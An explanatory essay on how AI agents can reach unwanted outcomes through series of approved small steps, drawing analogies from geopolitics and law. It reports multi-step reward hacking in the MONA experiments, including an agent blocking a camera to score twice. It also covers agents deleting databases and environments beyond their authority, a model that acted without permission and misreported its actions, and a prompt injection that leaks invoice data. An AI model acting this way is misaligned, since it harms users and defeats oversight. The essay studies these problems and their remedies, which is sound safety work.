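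Anthropic's instructions to the classifier use the user's request as a fixed baseline for what the agent may do. Anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

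In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and treating that approval as consent is the same mistake as in a slide by precedent. Classifiers can make this mistake even though they don't get tired, and Anthropic has not found a correction that prevents more trouble than it causes.

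The test does not show whether people would do better. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, which favours the human reviewers. Anthropic recommends auto mode over no checks, but not as a substitute for careful human review when a mistake would be serious.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually destroys the ability to oversee them. An agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than a person can follow, so the overseer relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. The overseer also does less of the work and loses the skill needed to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator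 is to take over when it fails.

Finally, if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent, they may reward requests that are easy to approve. An agent would then earn more reward for a confident summary that hides a problem than for a complicated one that reveals it. This would make agents harder for tired overseers to oversee, even though no developer intended it.

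The evidence is strongest for the use of shortcuts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Overseers' loss of skill is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. They cite no study that tested overseers' skills before and after months of work with agents. If the loss is real, it resembles the concessions in Fearon's model, because the work people hand over is also a source of their power to refuse. The effect on training is a prediction that depends on developers not checking whether the approvals were deserved.

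Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. That makes adaptation harder but not impossible, and the experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often may already be adapting. To the objection that better training will make agents trustworthy enough to need little oversight, they reply that training on human preferences can't guarantee this if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less critical. This is a good reason not to rely on approvals alone, but developers can also train agents on results that they check independently.

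A product decision can also remove people from the approval process without any loss of skill on their part. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it removed routine approval for most new users. They can still interrupt the agent, but first they have to notice that a series of ordinary-looking actions is leading to a result they did not intend.

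## Why an AI agent's approved actions may add up to something unwanted

A state that takes territory slice by slice usually does so on purpose, but an AI agent could take a similar series of steps without aiming for the result. Its training may have rewarded early steps that make later ones easier, its work may drift from the instruction, or it may use a permission granted for another task.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes this difference as one between "active" and "passive" loss of control. In active loss of control, an agent intentionally subverts human command. Passive loss of control can happen without that intention, if people trust an agent too much or its decisions become too numerous or complex to check. The overseer may see the same list of actions in both cases, but after a refusal, only an agent that is working towards a particular outcome has a reason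 to look for another way to reach it.

### Rewards that depend on later steps

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards as well as its own. An action at step *t* counts for

*r*ₜ + δ*r*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

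where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and δ is a discount factor, as in Fearon's model.

Suppose an overseer rates each action out of 10, the ratings are the rewards, and the discount factor δ is 1, so later rewards count as much as present ones. An agent repairing a website can restore a damaged file, which earns 8, or loosen an access setting, which earns 7. The next action earns 5 if the agent restored the file, but 9 if it loosened the setting, because the work then goes more smoothly. Training therefore favours loosening the setting, which earns 16 in total rather than 13, even though the overseer rated it lower than restoring the file. If δ were 0, only the present rating would count, and training would favour restoring the file.

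This can happen without the agent planning it. If the agent loosens the setting by chance and earns a high total reward, training makes it more likely to do so again.

### Approving one action at a time

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents". Before each action, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each option if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. It has to compare single actions, because if it compared whole sequences, it could choose one whose early steps influence how the overseer rates the later ones.

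At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns only from the reward for its present step, so the optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer's rating includes an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

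In the website example, an overseer who understands why the loose setting would help and accepts the risk can rate it 9 instead of 7, and the agent then learns to loosen the setting. If the overseer sees no benefit, the agent gains nothing from the smoother step that follows. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the present state and rewards, but not later ones. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to influence later ones too. MONA removes the reward for using one request to prepare the way for another, but the agent can still gain by making an action look better than it is, so its requests may still be dishonest.

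### What the two kinds of training taught

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would not want. MONA targets the multi-step form, which needs at least two steps that would not be enough separately. Farquhar and colleagues built three environments where this could happen, and in each they trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA.

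In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After ordinary training, the agent wrote correct but very easy tests, then programs that passed them but did badly on a better set of tests the researchers had kept back. Each step earned a good score, but together the steps produced bad code. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs, even though its scores came from the same sources.

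In another experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the agent did not mention nationality, but its summaries were more favourable to some nationalities than to others. It called a $5,000 loan relatively small for a Welsh teacher and "still significant" for an otherwise identical English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

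The third environment is a simple grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so an agent that learns from one step at a time has no reason to do it. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more likely it was to block the camera.

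These experiments show that ordinary training can teach an agent to take a step for its effect on a later score, but not how often this happens in commercial agents. The researchers designed the environments to make the problem visible, and both language environments had only two steps. They also told the coding model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. None of the three experiments had a person answering approval prompts, so the idea that an agent would learn to influence a person's later approvals is an inference from how these agents learned to influence later scores.

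### The price of short-sighted training

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good ideas that the overseer doesn't recognize. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing that move. In January 2025, when agents were much less capable, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They considered those systems' mistakes limited and mostly detectable, and suggested closer monitoring instead.

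MONA also stops working if the overseer's rating depends on the action's results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers rated each rewritten application by having a fixed copy of the model decide on it and scoring the decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality. This is a problem because checking results is a natural remedy for agents that learn to write persuasive requests. A thorough check can work, as the hidden tests would have for the bad programs, but a partial check rewards any action that satisfies the part being measured.

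A single step can also do harm. The coding agent could have written, in one step, a program that recognised the ten tests and printed the expected answers, and MONA would not have discouraged it. Developers therefore have to make each step too small to do serious damage and small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of short-sighted training, partly because a model might learn to pursue longer-range aims anyway. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA cannot rule this out. For instance, a model whose developers have given it a lasting character may pursue goals that the rewards in this stage of training did not encourage. MONA removes one cause of a harmful series of actions, but an overseer who sees such a series cannot conclude that the agent had ordinary training.

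*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when the overseer's foresight is imperfect. The original grid experiments mostly used ratings calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced these ratings with small models trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to good behaviour or to blocking the camera. The first two rows below use data released by Farquhar and colleagues, and the third comes from Heath's best run.

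| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal ratings | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned ratings | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also ran most versions only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have brought back either competence or cheating. It is still unknown how good an overseer's foresight has to be for MONA to produce a useful agent.

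### Drift without an aim

An agent may also drift far from its instructions through many small adjustments, without being rewarded for combining them. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found possible cases in two public collections of AI incidents totaling 3,754 records. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates and checking the rest, they had 695 incidents, which they sorted into 12 types of failure. An incident could belong to several types.

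They classed 56 incidents as "accumulated behavioral drift", in which an agent's behaviour gradually moves, over repeated interactions, away from its role or from what the user currently wants. In one, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. It was supposed to make a profit, but customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give goods away. It eventually set prices to zero, bought a live fish and went broke.

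Here the agent is more like the defender than the challenger in a case of salami tactics, because its customers made the demands and it gave way. The agent could make these concessions by itself, so the owner had no series of requests to approve or refuse.

The direction of the pressure matters more than the size of each change. If each decision is equally likely to move an agent's work one unit towards leniency or one unit towards strictness, the moves partly cancel out. The work is typically about 10 units from where it started after 100 decisions, and about 100 units after 10,000. If 55% of the moves are towards leniency, the average shift is also 10 units after 100 decisions, but 1,000 after 10,000. Customers hardly ever ask a shop to raise its prices, so an agent that is slightly too willing to please them can become much more lenient without intending to.

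The vending case can't show whether time alone would have changed the agent's behaviour. To find out, researchers could run the same business twice for three weeks, once with customers who bargain and once with customers who don't, and regularly compare the agent's decisions with the original profit goal. If the agent became more generous only in the run with bargaining, the cause would be pressure from customers rather than the length of the task.

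### What a collection of incidents can't count

The 56 drift incidents make up 8% of the collection, but this figure can't tell us what share of agent failures drift causes or what share of agents drift. Like the incident reports on automatic approval, the collections leave out tasks that went well, and they depend on what people noticed and made public. Wang and colleagues warn that the collections may contain too many severe failures, consumer products and cases from the English-language press. Companies rarely publicise a failure they catch internally.

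Incident collections probably miss gradual failures more often than sudden ones. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, while a series of small changes may never look like an incident, or only its final step may be recorded. The collections also don't record how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, or whether the agent had to pass an approval check, so we can't tell from them how many harmful outcomes arose from a series of approved actions.

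The search also missed some cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed nearly 230 cases in total. All 23 fit the existing types of failure, which supports the list of types but doesn't show how common each type is.

The word "agent" is broad here too. In 43 of the 56 drift incidents, a person was involved each time the system contributed. These include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users steered into posting racist messages within sixteen hours of its release in 2016. Only 13 involved a system that acted by itself between points of human involvement, the situation closest to a modern coding agent's.

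### Permissions that outlast the task

Permissions that an agent keeps after a task ends can combine with permissions from other tasks. An agent that keeps permission to read customer records from one task and permission to send email from another can email the records to someone. Five lasting permissions form 10 possible pairs, and 20 form 190. An overseer who considers only the newest permission doesn't examine any of these combinations.

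Wang and colleagues classified 44 incidents as "overextension of delegated authority", in which permission given for one purpose extends to other activities. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed this rule. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and a service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

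Kiro received the engineer's access all at once, although Wang and colleagues define this type of failure as a gradual extension. A coding agent from the company Cursor also gained its authority in one step, through an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete live data, and the agent used it to erase a company's main database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In both cases, as on a slippery slope, the first decision removed the occasion to refuse the second, because an agent that already had access needed nobody's approval for the deletion.

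A permission can also remain in effect after the person who gave it tries to withdraw it. Microsoft's Copilot could still return material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private, because it relied on copies made while they were public.

Memory can also carry information from one task to another. Users complained that ChatGPT addressed them by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even when they had switched off its memory. The harm was slight, but an agent that remembers earlier approvals could treat them as permission for new tasks. It could also learn how much a particular overseer tolerates, as a challenger may learn from a defender's concessions. Either could happen even if the agent had planned nothing when it made the earlier requests.

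### Agents that don't ask

There is more direct evidence that agents exceed their authority within a single task. The most common type of incident in Wang and colleagues' collection is the "boundary violation" (261 incidents), in which an agent does more than the user thought they had delegated. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. In 170 of the 261 incidents, though, a person was involved each time the AI contributed, and some concern a single unwanted output, such as a photo edit that changed a student's apparent race.

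The problem also appears in recent models. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, identified these as "scope authorization" and deception. The model would push ahead without asking the user for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about which actions it had taken.

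An agent that pushes ahead without asking presents its overseer with something more like a fait accompli than a series of sliced requests. Its dishonesty still matters when the steps are small, because an overseer who relies on the agent's own account can't keep an accurate total. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, also reports that the model did worse in both evaluations, but none of these three reports gives a rate of misbehavior. The evidence comes from internal tests of a model that was never released to the public.

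An agent might act without asking first because asking brings it no reward. Overman and Bayati model a situation in which an agent either acts or asks at each step, while its overseer either trusts it or checks. A check can change the action only if the agent has asked. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 1, a harmful action carries a penalty of 50, and a check always prevents the harm. If the agent's reward includes both penalties, it should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 2%. If its reward includes only the penalty for asking, it should never ask.

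Overman and Bayati prove that, if the rewards of agent and overseer fit together in a particular way, the agent can't benefit from acting more independently when doing so makes the overseer worse off. Designers have to create those conditions, and the proof doesn't show that existing products meet them. In a test with simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, two language models playing the agent and the overseer learned to reduce safety violations. Unlike MONA, this approach lets the agent learn from later consequences, so it is safe only if the reward penalizes harmful cumulative outcomes. If the reward depends on each action separately, an agent could learn to ask about dangerous-looking actions and still carry out a harmful series of ordinary ones.

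### Has an agent sliced its requests on purpose?

The examples that Wang and colleagues describe and the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra show agents that drifted, kept too much access or acted without asking. None of them involves a deployed agent that deliberately split a request its overseer would have refused into smaller ones. The closest experimental evidence of that is the MONA work, in which ordinary training taught agents to use one step to raise the score of the next.

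The absence of a clear case is only weak evidence that deliberate slicing doesn't happen. Wang and colleagues classified incidents by what observers could see and did not try to infer intentions, so their collection could include a deliberate series labeled as something else. Coding agents also normally make small requests, because they run one command after another whether or not anyone might object. It is therefore hard to tell from a long list of minor approvals why the agent divided the work as it did.

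Researchers could test whether an agent divides its work to avoid a refusal by giving it the same task twice, once with an overseer who would approve the whole job and once with an overseer who would refuse the whole job but accept its parts. They would tell the agent which overseer it had. If it divides its work for practical reasons, its requests to both should be about the same size. If its requests to the second overseer were much smaller, it was probably trying to avoid a refusal.

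## Ways to stop a series of small steps, and what they cost

A remedy works by removing something that the mechanism driving the steps needs, so a remedy that stops a rival's small steps may do little about a judge's. Most remedies also stop some harmless steps.

### Punishing small steps

Small steps succeed against a defender whose only response is far too large for any one of them. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, proposed dividing the threat into small parts too. A government that gives foreign aid can hardly threaten to end all of it over each small misuse, because ending it would hurt both sides. It can more believably threaten a small cut for each small misuse, and if the recipient doubts this, a few cuts will show that the threat is real.

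If the donor cuts 2 units of aid for every unit misused, the recipient loses as much from ten misuses of 0.1 units as from one misuse of 1 unit. A proportional punishment therefore removes the advantage of splitting the misuse into small steps.

The defender has to notice every step and carry out many small punishments. It must also be able to divide the punishment into small parts, which is difficult if its main weapon is war. And the other side must be able to see the punishment. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that countries with sound policies would receive more aid and others less. But it had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid.

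A defender that cannot answer every step can answer a few at random. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling suggests that a country whose commitments are vague may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't need to, like "an occasional booby trap placed at random". Suppose each step gains the challenger 1, and the defender responds to 5% of steps by undoing them and imposing a loss. The challenger should stop if that loss is more than 19, because the 5% chance of the loss then outweighs the 95% chance of gaining 1. With steps of 0.1, a loss of 1.9 is enough. Taking smaller steps therefore makes the challenger worse off, since each step carries the same risk for a smaller gain.

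The drawback is that the defender will sometimes punish a genuine accident, or start the fight it wanted to avoid. Schelling also doubted that a government could seem impulsive forever when it has to appear responsible.

### Leaving the decision to fight with the challenger

Maass recommends in *Salami Tactics* that defenders act before a fait accompli, so that the challenger would have to start any confrontation. They can fortify important places, watch likely targets and lengthen the time an invader needs to secure control. They should do much of this openly, because a rival that sees the obstacles may not try.

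One of his examples is NATO's decision in 2016 to send battalions to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. He thinks such forces work best when they can help hold the ground, rather than merely guarantee that an attack would kill allied soldiers. Such defences also help when a concession would make the next demand harder to refuse, if they protect the places the defender needs to hold everything else.

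When a step still succeeds, Maass wants defenders to have punishments milder than war ready, such as sanctions, cyber operations or a fait accompli of their own elsewhere. He would also hold states responsible for the groups they sponsor, which takes away the excuse that private citizens acted alone.

Maass admits that the main problem is expense. Challengers choose places that matter little to the defender, so guarding all of them may not be worthwhile. For example, if a defender would otherwise lose two of ten places, each worth 5, guarding all ten at 3 each would mean spending 30 to save 10.

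A strong commitment also removes the defender's freedom to back down. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island they could hardly have evacuated under fire. If the Communists had attacked, the troops would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them. This made an attack riskier for the Communists, but it also tied the Americans to an island they might have preferred to give up.

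### Legal rules that hold a line

Rizzo and Whitman examine several ways to prevent a slide by precedent. If nothing can separate a good first decision from a bad later one, people can weigh the two together and accept or reject both. But people usually look for a way to keep the first and block the second.

The simplest way is an arbitrary stopping rule. The US Constitution forbids the execution of people with an intellectual disability, a condition with no sharp boundary. A state could draw the line at an IQ of 70, so that courts would apply a number instead of comparing each defendant with the last one. This removes the vagueness that a sorites slide depends on. But people may then argue about the rule instead of the case, and courts will decide some cases near the line wrongly. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a strict cut-off at 70, partly because IQ tests have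 a margin of error.

Courts can also appeal to a rule's purpose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. A series of analogies might extend it to wheelchairs, but a judge who remembers that the rule exists to protect pedestrians from serious accidents will allow wheelchairs. This works only when the purpose is clearer than the rule. American courts may not treat a work as obscene if it has "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value", but judges disagree about what has value, so the appeal to purpose replaces one vague term with another.

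A compromise is to choose a clear rule with a good reason behind it. For example, courts could cancel contracts signed under physical threat, because a judge can usually tell whether there was such a threat and because it often means that the signer did not really agree. But this rule would cancel a contract if one party had threatened to pull out a nearly bald man's last hair, and uphold it if the threat had been to describe the other party's abusive childhood in frightening detail. Results like these create pressure to change the rule.

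Another option is to weaken precedent. If the professor's decision to excuse one student gave the next no claim to be excused, neither vague analogies nor a few lenient judges could start a slide towards more exceptions. English courts of chancery once worked like this, deciding each case only for the people involved. The drawback is that similar people may receive different treatment. And if refusals still count as precedents while exceptions do not, courts may make too few exceptions.

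American free speech law deliberately accepts this kind of imbalance. Courts interpret speech-protecting decisions broadly and treat restrictions as narrow exceptions. This makes sense only for people who fear too much restriction more than too much harmful speech.

A presumption allows exceptions without giving up the rule. Suppose courts presume that a defendant with an IQ of 70 or less has an intellectual disability unless the prosecution proves otherwise. A prosecutor cannot rebut that presumption by arguing only that 70 is hardly different from 71. Exceptions can also protect a rule by dealing with its hardest cases. For example, some people under 18 can ask a court for adult status, which makes the age limit easier to defend. But each exception can become a precedent for another with a weaker justification.

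Finally, a constitution or a supermajority requirement can make the rule itself harder to change. This helps against both precedent and majorities created by an earlier step. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of the American voting age, which might drift month by month if ordinary majorities or courts could adjust it. However, the Constitution blocks this drift in only one direction, since states may not raise the age above 18 but may lower it.

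Advocates can also change a vague constitutional rule by reinterpreting it. A supermajority requirement can protect the result of a slide, as in Volokh's marijuana example.

### A presumption against small changes

People let small changes pass because studying each one isn't worth the effort. Volokh suggests a rule of thumb for subjects people care strongly about: oppose even a small change unless it has great benefits. This spares voters most of the effort of studying each proposal. Judges could apply the same rule of thumb in close cases about new exceptions to a right. After the first few exceptions, people may still think the rule protecting the right holds, but after enough of them, some may conclude that no rule is left.

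Groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association encourage their supporters to think like this, and often look extreme as a result. Volokh also discusses a harsher version, which he calls distasteful, in which voters presume against any proposal from a group that wants much broader changes later. This rule is easy to follow because voters who know little about a proposal usually know who supports it. But they would reject some good ideas because of who proposed them, and some voters will find the rule unfair. Blocking a modest measure can also backfire if an angry public then demands a drastic one.

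### Good first steps lost to fear

Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for the loss when people reject a good first step because they fear a later one. Most voters might think gun registration worthwhile by itself, but it will fail if enough of them expect it to lead to confiscation. The loss occurs even if confiscation would never have followed.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, another instalment of Volokh's article, proposes making the first step safer by making the later one less likely. Suppose a voter would gain 10 from gun registration and lose 100 from confiscation, and registration raises the chance of confiscation from 5% to 20%. The added expected loss is 15, so the voter should oppose registration. If a constitutional right to own guns reduced those chances to 2% and 8%, the added loss would be only 6, and the voter could support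 it. Limiting what the government may do can therefore make moderate regulation easier to pass.

The effect depends on whether voters trust the courts to enforce the right. The right may also change opinions over time, and judges or voters who come to value it more may eventually abolish registration too.

Other safeguards block other mechanisms. If courts readily accept distinctions between groups, a legislature can fund secular private schools without worrying that a judge will extend the money to religious ones. If a legislature passes a new gun control and relaxes an old one at the same time, neither side looks like the winner, so neither gains momentum. But if the new control is a gun register, it still makes confiscation easier to enforce.

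A promise to stop is less effective than any of these. In September 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, defended a measure on cigarette machines by saying there was no "slippery slope" to a total ban on smoking in public places. That assurance bound nobody, and in 2000 the commission banned smoking in public places, including restaurants and taverns. The first measure may not have caused the second, and residents may have welcomed both.

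### Showing the overseer the combined result

With an AI agent, the most direct remedy is to judge the combined result of its actions against the user's original instruction, which provides a fixed baseline instead of a moving one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to help overseers do this.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send files, and the file name looks ordinary. An overseer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, even though the file contains the invoice details the user wanted to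 withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because an overseer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier actions. A request to send the file to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, which is visible in the request itself.

The proposed "Cumulative Consent Ledger" shows the user's original words, the exact action the agent wants to take, and a sentence that combines the action with its relevant history. In the example, that sentence begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The overseer decides whether this breaks the instruction. A proper file of totals would also have been built from invoice rows, so the overseer may have to follow the sentence's links to the recorded events to see whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

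Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, tested four interfaces, with 20 people using each. Each participant decided on six harmless and six harmful requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The first interface was a plain prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the action. The third also showed the original instruction and a complete chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence.

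| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct answers about the situation | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. After adjustment for the type of task and other factors, the difference between the ledger and the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided about five seconds faster with it.

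The ledger also did not help with the most complicated violations. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the ledger. One sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files.

People using the ledger also spent about twice as long on each decision as those with a plain prompt, rated the work as much more demanding, and refused more legitimate requests. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, and people approved and refused each kind at the same rates as in the experiment, replacing the plain prompt with the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones. It would also take nearly five more hours, based on the median decision times. That could be worthwhile for payments or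 medical records, but probably not for routine edits to a document.

Real overseers would probably not keep the same rates. People who rarely see a harmful request may stop reading the ledger carefully, as they do with other prompts. A confident but mistaken summary could also mislead them, and Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would catch such mistakes.

### Letting a monitor block the action

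The ledger depends on a program that records what the agent does, rather than on the agent's own account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the program records which earlier files and data the new file came from. Before an important action, the program compares the likely effect with the user's instruction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

Hossain and colleagues tested this monitor separately from the human participants. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It found 69 of the 80 cumulative violations in this set. It found only 48 when the researchers removed the links between files, and only 16 when they removed its record of the accumulated effects of earlier actions.

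The monitor can also block actions by itself. With two small language models acting as agents, blocking reduced the number of attacks that led to unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120. The number of legitimate tasks they completed fell slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106, also out of 120. But when the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking every unknown action reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

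Unlike MONA, which changes what an agent learns, this remedy works the same way whether the agent planned the steps, drifted into them or followed a hidden instruction. However, it needs an instruction clear enough to check the steps against. If the user changes the task halfway through, the monitor also needs the new instruction, or it will enforce the old one.

### Approval tiers and permissions that expire

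Careful review takes too long to apply to everything, so many designers sort actions into tiers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "Approval Gate" that blocks some dangerous actions automatically, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo that damage.

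Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) surveyed practices for managing AI agents and found similar designs at several companies. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a human reviewer.

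Tiers reduce approval fatigue by reserving attention for decisions where a mistake would matter most. If an agent proposes 60 actions and only five are irreversible, reviewing those five for 33 seconds each takes less than three minutes, while reviewing all 60 at that pace takes 33 minutes. But the system has to sort the actions correctly. If it is too strict, it interrupts people with safe requests, and if it is too lenient, it lets dangerous actions through without review.

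Tiers can also let a series of low-risk actions do serious harm without a person reviewing any of them. Huang and Zhou therefore recommend limits on the total damage an agent can do, such as a sandbox, restrictions on network access and a maximum budget. An agent that may spend $20 at a time without asking, but no more than $100 altogether, must stop after five purchases of $20 or a hundred of $1. Splitting the purchases doesn't help, because the overall limit is a fixed baseline. But the limit also stops useful work once the money runs out.

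Permissions that expire limit how much an agent can combine access from separate tasks. If the agent receives two permissions for each of ten tasks and loses them when the task ends, only ten pairs are ever active, instead of the 190 that twenty lasting permissions would form. The overseer gets more prompts, because each new task requires granting access again. Expiry also doesn't remove data the agent has already copied. An agent could save customer records during one task and email the file during another, so the system still needs to track where the file came from.

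### When small steps are safer than one large decision

All these remedies slow useful changes along with harmful ones. The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, argued that small steps are often the best way to make policy. He thought that an administrator dealing with inflation, for example, could not really rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy. Administrators instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one and adjust it when they see the results. This makes a mistake easier to find, and they can correct it before it grows.

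Suppose a reform has a 70% chance of a gain of 10 and a 30% chance of a loss of 20. Adopting it all at once is worth 1 on average. If the government first tries a tenth of the reform, a bad result causes a loss of only 2. If undoing the trial adds a loss of 1, and a good trial leads to the full reform, the average value rises to 6.1.

This advantage disappears if the government can't stop after a bad trial, or if the harm appears only after the last step. It also depends on people judging the trial correctly. Volokh warns that they may credit a new law with a fall in crime that had another cause, and that the law's supporters may be the ones who evaluate it. The law's benefits may also be easier to see than its harms.

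Small steps are therefore safer than one large decision when people can detect the harm early, know what caused it, and still reverse all the steps that contributed to it, not just the latest one. The town, for example, could have rejected the upgrade to its cameras, but it could not recover the money already spent on them. The self-torturer would have had little to fear from trying one more setting if he could always have returned to zero.

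It is better to decide on the whole series before taking a step that cannot be reversed. In the invoice example, however many times the agent copied rows, renamed files and rewrote the report, the overseer could still delete everything. Once the agent sends the file to the auditor, nobody can be sure of getting the information back. A full comparison with the original instruction is therefore most valuable just before the agent sends the file.
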